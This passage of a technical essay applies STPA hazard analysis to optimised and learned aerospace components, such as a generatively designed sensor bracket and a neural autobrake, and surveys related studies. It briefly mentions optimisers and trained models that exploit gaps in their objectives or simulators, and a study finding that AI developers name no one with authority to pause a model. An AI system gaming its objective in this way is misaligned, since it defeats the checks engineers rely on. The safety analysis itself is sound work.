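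Rowanhill and colleagues acknowledge that the argument only partly satisfies the requirement about hazardous events, because it covers only hazards that the filter's constraints prevent. They also lacked time to examine other important sections, including those on systems and control behaviour. Their work describes the evidence a future applicant would need, but does not report that any aircraft has passed.

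The National Academies make hazard analysis the first step of a safety assessment and state that safety analysis depends on "correct and complete knowledge" of the system, which nobody has for a neural network. They expect run-time monitoring to become more important for learned components but do not consider it sufficient. They conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because their training discounts rare events, and that developers must redesign them to maintain verified accuracy in all intended conditions. A monitor for a neural autobrake would therefore supplement work on the network's own reliability. Hobbs and colleagues similarly say in their tutorial that run-time assurance should not replace all confidence in the main controller.

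Flight tests of learned controllers, such as the XQ-58A flight in July 2023, have relied on several layers of protection. That September, machine-learning agents flew the X-62 in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board. The plan for Have Leash adds risk in stages. Engineers would first test the filter with a scripted controller in place of the network, and could use a simulated lead aircraft before flying near a real one. They would then compare a network trained with the filter against one trained without it, because a network that always trains with a filter might come to depend on it and never learn to avoid the limits itself.

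## Analysing the process that produced the design

A run-time filter can't limit the optimised bracket that holds the wheel speed sensor, but analysts can apply STPA to the decisions that people and a program made in shaping the bracket. They can also apply STPA to the training choices that produced the learned autobrake's weights.

### The design loop as a control structure

In a typical design loop, engineers give a design tool a specification. The tool proposes a design, a simulator scores it, and the tool uses the score to propose a better one. After many rounds, someone decides whether to release the result.

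| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying engineers | Design tool | Objective, loads, materials | Finished designs and their scores | What the bracket will have to withstand |
| Design tool | Candidate bracket | Add or remove metal | The simulator's score | The specification and the simulator's physics |
| Releasing engineer | Brackets in service | Release, reject, withdraw | Simulation, test and maintenance reports | Whether the bracket is safe in the conditions it will meet |

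The simulator acts as a sensor, and the bracket is a controlled process. For the autobrake, a training program takes the place of the design tool and adjusts the network's weights to increase its reward. The network is therefore a controlled process during training and a controller once it is in the aircraft. The retraining loop that Senczyszyn and colleagues proposed for their drone has the same structure.

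Analysing the process that produced the design helps because people wrote down much of what serves as the design tool's process model. An analyst who can't read the autobrake's process model can still read the objective, the simulator's code and the list of training conditions.

### When the tool only searches

This works best for a tool that only searches, changing a design at random or by formula and keeping the changes that improve the score. For the bracket, the search solves a problem of this form:

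minimise m(x) subject to σ_j(x) ≤ σ_max for every load case j in L

Here x is the shape of the bracket, m(x) is its mass, σ_j(x) is the highest stress in it under load case j, and σ_max is the highest stress the metal can bear. L is the list of load cases the engineers supplied, such as vibration during braking and the pull of the sensor's cable. Anyone can check whether a particular load is on the list.

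Leaving out a load matters more for an optimised part than for a conventional one. If a strut helps only when someone pushes the bracket sideways, and L contains no sideways push, removing the strut reduces the mass and breaks no constraint, so the program will remove it. An engineer designing by hand might have kept the strut out of habit, or used thicker metal than necessary because the workshop stocked it, and so accidentally added strength that optimisation would remove.

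Suppose the largest load in L is 300 newtons and the engineers require the bracket to survive 1.5 times that, or 450 newtons. A mechanic who puts 60 kilograms of his weight on the bracket applies about 590 newtons, probably in a direction the program never evaluated.

People who have read the specification may still not foresee how the search will satisfy it. Bird and Layzell knew their own scoring rule and were still surprised when circuits satisfied it by picking up radio signals. If the simulator contains errors, a search that tries thousands of designs may also settle on one that scores well only because of an error.

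If the search runs on physical hardware, nobody can list everything that affects the score. But records of the search can show which conditions never varied. An analyst who didn't understand how Thompson's tone-detecting circuit worked could still have noticed that it evolved at one temperature, in one part of one chip.

### When the tool brings its own knowledge

Now suppose the engineers replace the search program with a generative model trained on millions of drawings of existing parts. It might round off the bracket's edges because many parts that people handle have rounded edges. It might also copy a thin mounting from office equipment. Neither feature would come from the specification, and a list of the training drawings, if one existed, wouldn't show what the model had learned from them.

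In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of how much unlisted knowledge a generator can contribute. They ran their tool, which uses language models to draft STPA analyses, on a description of itself. They then searched the drafts by keyword for eight principles for governing such tools, including logging every call to the model. A pair of strong models together produced all eight, while a weaker pair produced three. Both pairs had the same instructions and description, so the difference came from the models.

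Tetteh and colleagues take this as evidence that a capable model can derive the principles from the tool's design. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the instructions in both runs already contained the eight principles. In a more informative run without the instructions, the weaker pair produced six of the eight, and it averaged about 4.7 over three runs. The tool's description names at least one of the principles, so some of these came from the description, but the rest probably came from the models' training.

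Written instructions still influence such a generator. Tetteh and colleagues scored responses to 20 requests designed to provoke bad analyses. Adding 21 specific principles for writing an analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect.

The generator is therefore an opaque controller inside the design loop, and replacing it changes the tool's process model even if the specification stays the same. If the tool uses a pretrained generator and a load case is missing from the specification, an analyst can conclude only that nobody checked the bracket against that load. The generator may still have made the bracket strong enough, whereas nothing in a pure search would have done so.

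### Releasing a part that people will handle

The release decision needs the same analysis whichever tool proposed the design. The analyst uses STPA's usual four headings.

| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | R-1: the engineer does not release a stronger bracket while aircraft are flying with one that cracks |
| Given | R-2: the engineer releases a bracket that mechanics will damage by gripping, cleaning or repairing it |
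| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | R-3: the engineer releases the bracket before its vibration test, and it resonates when the anti-skid function pulses the brakes |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | R-4: the engineer leaves the release in force after an airline starts to use a cleaning fluid that corrodes the metal |

R-2 leads to a loss scenario that no amount of simulation would reveal:

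*The specification lists braking loads and vibration, and the bracket passes them all. During a wheel change, a mechanic steadies himself on the bracket and bends a strut. The sensor now sits too far from the wheel to register every turn, so the BSCU receives a wheel speed that is too low. It concludes that the wheel is skidding and releases the brake, and the aircraft decelerates too little (H-4.1).*

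The last of the Handbook's four causes explains the releasing engineer's false belief, because the design never provided the feedback needed to correct it. The simulator contains no people, so no number of additional runs can show whether a bracket will survive handling by a mechanic.

Cleaning and repair raise similar problems. An optimised shape may have narrow gaps that trap water and de-icing fluid. If a strut cracks, a mechanic can't judge whether the crack matters, because nobody can say what the strut is for. The manual for a conventional bracket might permit small cracks where the load is low. For the optimised bracket, the safest rule is probably to replace the whole part.

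Engineers can fill the gap by adding load cases for hands, tools and boots, and by giving mechanics a printed copy of the bracket to handle before release. They can also ask mechanics to help draw the control structure. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a similar step for algorithms used by public bodies. Participants, including indirect stakeholders committed to the public interest, mapped the system, and the researchers then based a full STPA on their maps.

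R-4 requires someone with the authority to withdraw the bracket and the information to know when to do so. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, found this missing from the published rules of companies that develop advanced AI. They combined the companies' safety frameworks, the law and other public documents into a description of one generic developer that uses its own AI agents to write code. The description named someone who could expand the use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who could reduce it. Four other control actions, including reporting incidents and pausing a model, also had no named controller.

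Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have such controllers without disclosing them. Their result is a list of questions for the companies, and an outsider can produce such a list without knowing anything about a model's internals.

The releasing engineer may also rely on automatic checks. Tetteh and colleagues' tool blocks the emailed and PDF versions of an analysis until eight checks find no errors or an engineer records a reason for overriding them. The checks look for faults such as vague wording and citations of unverified standards, so a clearly written analysis that overlooks a hazard could pass all of them.

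### Missing conditions in learned systems

Analysts have seldom applied STPA to the development of learned components. Of the 31 papers in Qi and colleagues' survey, only two modelled development as well as operation. Qi and colleagues argue that a learned component can fail because of its data, architecture or training, and that observing failures in service can't fully reveal these causes.

DeepSTPA extends the control structure by adding the developers' work, from preparing the data or simulated environment through training and evaluation to deployment, and by dividing the network into its layers. When applied to a car's learned emergency braking controller, it identified unsafe actions by the developer, such as designing an incomplete reward function, for instance by forgetting a secondary goal, or choosing the wrong training settings. An analysis of the finished car would list the wrong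 braking command but not these actions.

These entries are unfinished by the Handbook's rules because they lack a context. "Incomplete reward function design" doesn't specify which goal is missing or when its absence becomes dangerous. An engineer could act on a fuller version, such as "the developer includes no penalty for hard braking although other cars will be following closely."

The entries for the network's layers are even more general. One is that a layer extracts too little information because it scans its input in steps that are too large. Another is that the network's estimate of an action's value differs from the true value. Qi and colleagues attribute this error to causes such as rare rewards and poor generalisation, and list remedies such as more varied training data. These are all standard in reinforcement learning, and none is specific to braking. Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA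 as more comprehensive than STPA, but also slower and more complex. They do not report how many hazards each method found.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three systems, analysing stages of each such as collecting data, developing the model and using it. They found more specific gaps and turned the experience into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

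| System | Type of model | A gap in its development |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies | Linear regression | The training data may include features that exist only because doctors already suspected sepsis |
| Insulin dosing in an artificial pancreas | Reinforcement learning | The simulated patients may leave out under-represented groups |
| Creating storyboards from text | Generative image model | The model's developers have no feedback channel to the people who assembled the dataset |

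In the sepsis example, a model could score well on the data by detecting the doctors' suspicion, and would then give no warning until the doctors were already worried. An analyst can discover this risk by asking how the hospital collected its records, without looking at the model.

In the insulin case, the developer is the controller, and the control actions include writing the reward function, building the simulated environment, choosing the inputs and deciding when to evaluate the model. A reward for quickly lowering blood glucose might harm the patient's long-term health. The training program never receives feedback about patients missing from the simulation, just as the bracket's simulator gave none about the mechanics it left out.

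The case studies show that analysts can find such gaps, but not how many they miss. One lead analyst did most of the work, and experts and co-authors checked the results. The sepsis and insulin systems were still in research, so there was no record of accidents to compare with the analysis. An earlier study, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), shows that the method can be used without detailed information about the model. It covered text-to-image tools at three stages, and each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours.

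### Developers as controllers

The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space programmes, used STPA to analyse one of its own language-processing systems (Crombie and Byrne, 2023, *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*). The system reads managers' weekly reports and looks for problems that affect several customers, such as a shortage of supplies at a launch base. One language model picks out negative paragraphs. Another compares them and marks those from different customers that are at least 65% similar. People then review the results.

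Crombie and Byrne drew 13 small control structures around the system. In one, the language model's developer is the controller and the tuning of the model is the controlled process. The developer sets criteria for tuning and receives the training results as feedback. The developer's process model is a single number, the language model's false positive rate so far. Nobody can interpret the language model's millions of parameters, but an analyst can easily ask how this number might be wrong. The test reports might be out of date, for example, or come from only a few managers.

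The analysis produced 69 loss scenarios that involve unsafe control actions, 86 that don't, and over 100 proposed mitigations. One hazard is that managers leave bad news out of their reports. The problem is then missing from the model's input, and the model can't find it however well it works. The proposed constraint is guidance for managers, not a change to the model. It encourages them to report negatives, with the number and source of negative items as feedback.

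Crombie and Byrne also analysed a planned neural network for finding faint objects in infrared images. They found that the developers needed tools to study the image data and the statistics from the programs monitoring the network. Their slides don't report whether any findings from either system prevented a failure.

### How these studies treat opacity

Rismani and colleagues studied whether opacity requires changes to STPA. They conclude in their abstract that STPA's concepts apply to AI but need "targeted adaptations", and state in their conclusion that the concepts "apply readily". Both descriptions are fair, because their main adaptation to opacity is to draw the boundary around development and use instead of around the model. Developers told the researchers that they had little insight into or control over what a model learns, but that they did control the data and the design choices.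 PHASE also allows analysts to record changes in a model's internal representations as changes in its process model, but doesn't explain how to find those changes.

Other studies list opacity among the hazards. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* does so because an opaque decision-making algorithm affects many stakeholders, and PHASE lists a sepsis model's lack of interpretability. In the Handbook's terms, opacity is closer to a cause than a hazard. It is more useful to treat it as missing feedback and ask who needs what information. A doctor who doesn't know why the sepsis alarm sounded may order the wrong test. Showing the doctor which measurements raised the estimated risk would help.

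Crombie and Byrne include the hazard that the model's logic is flawed and misses a whole category of important risks. Their constraint is that the chief engineer's office periodically reviews the model's "logic and design." Nobody can review a large language model's logic by reading it, as they could a conventional program's. The office could instead have people read a sample of the reports in which the model found nothing, to check whether it was missing a category of risk.

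Unlike PHASE, *UniSTPA* (2025) tries to look inside the model. It extends STPA to driving systems in which learned models do everything from perceiving the road to steering, and criticises analyses that treat the whole system as one black box. It covers data collection and training as well as the interactions between the model's internal modules. Dividing a model this way helps when its designers gave the modules distinct jobs, but a small braking network may not have such modules.

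### Two networks from the same process

Suppose engineers train the learned autobrake twice with the same reward, simulator and landings, changing only the random numbers that set its initial weights. One network may learn to compare wheel speed with the inertial reference unit, while the other relies on wheel speed alone. An analysis of the design process would be identical for both, although only the second would mistake locked wheels for a stopped aircraft.

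The analysis can establish whether the training landings ever included locked wheels. If they didn't, neither network received any feedback about them, and engineers should add such landings to the training and the tests. If they did, each network had a chance to learn the difference, but only tests or a study of its internals could show whether it had. Engineers must also test the bracket, because analysing the design process can reveal that nobody considered a mechanic's weight, but not which strut would bend under it.
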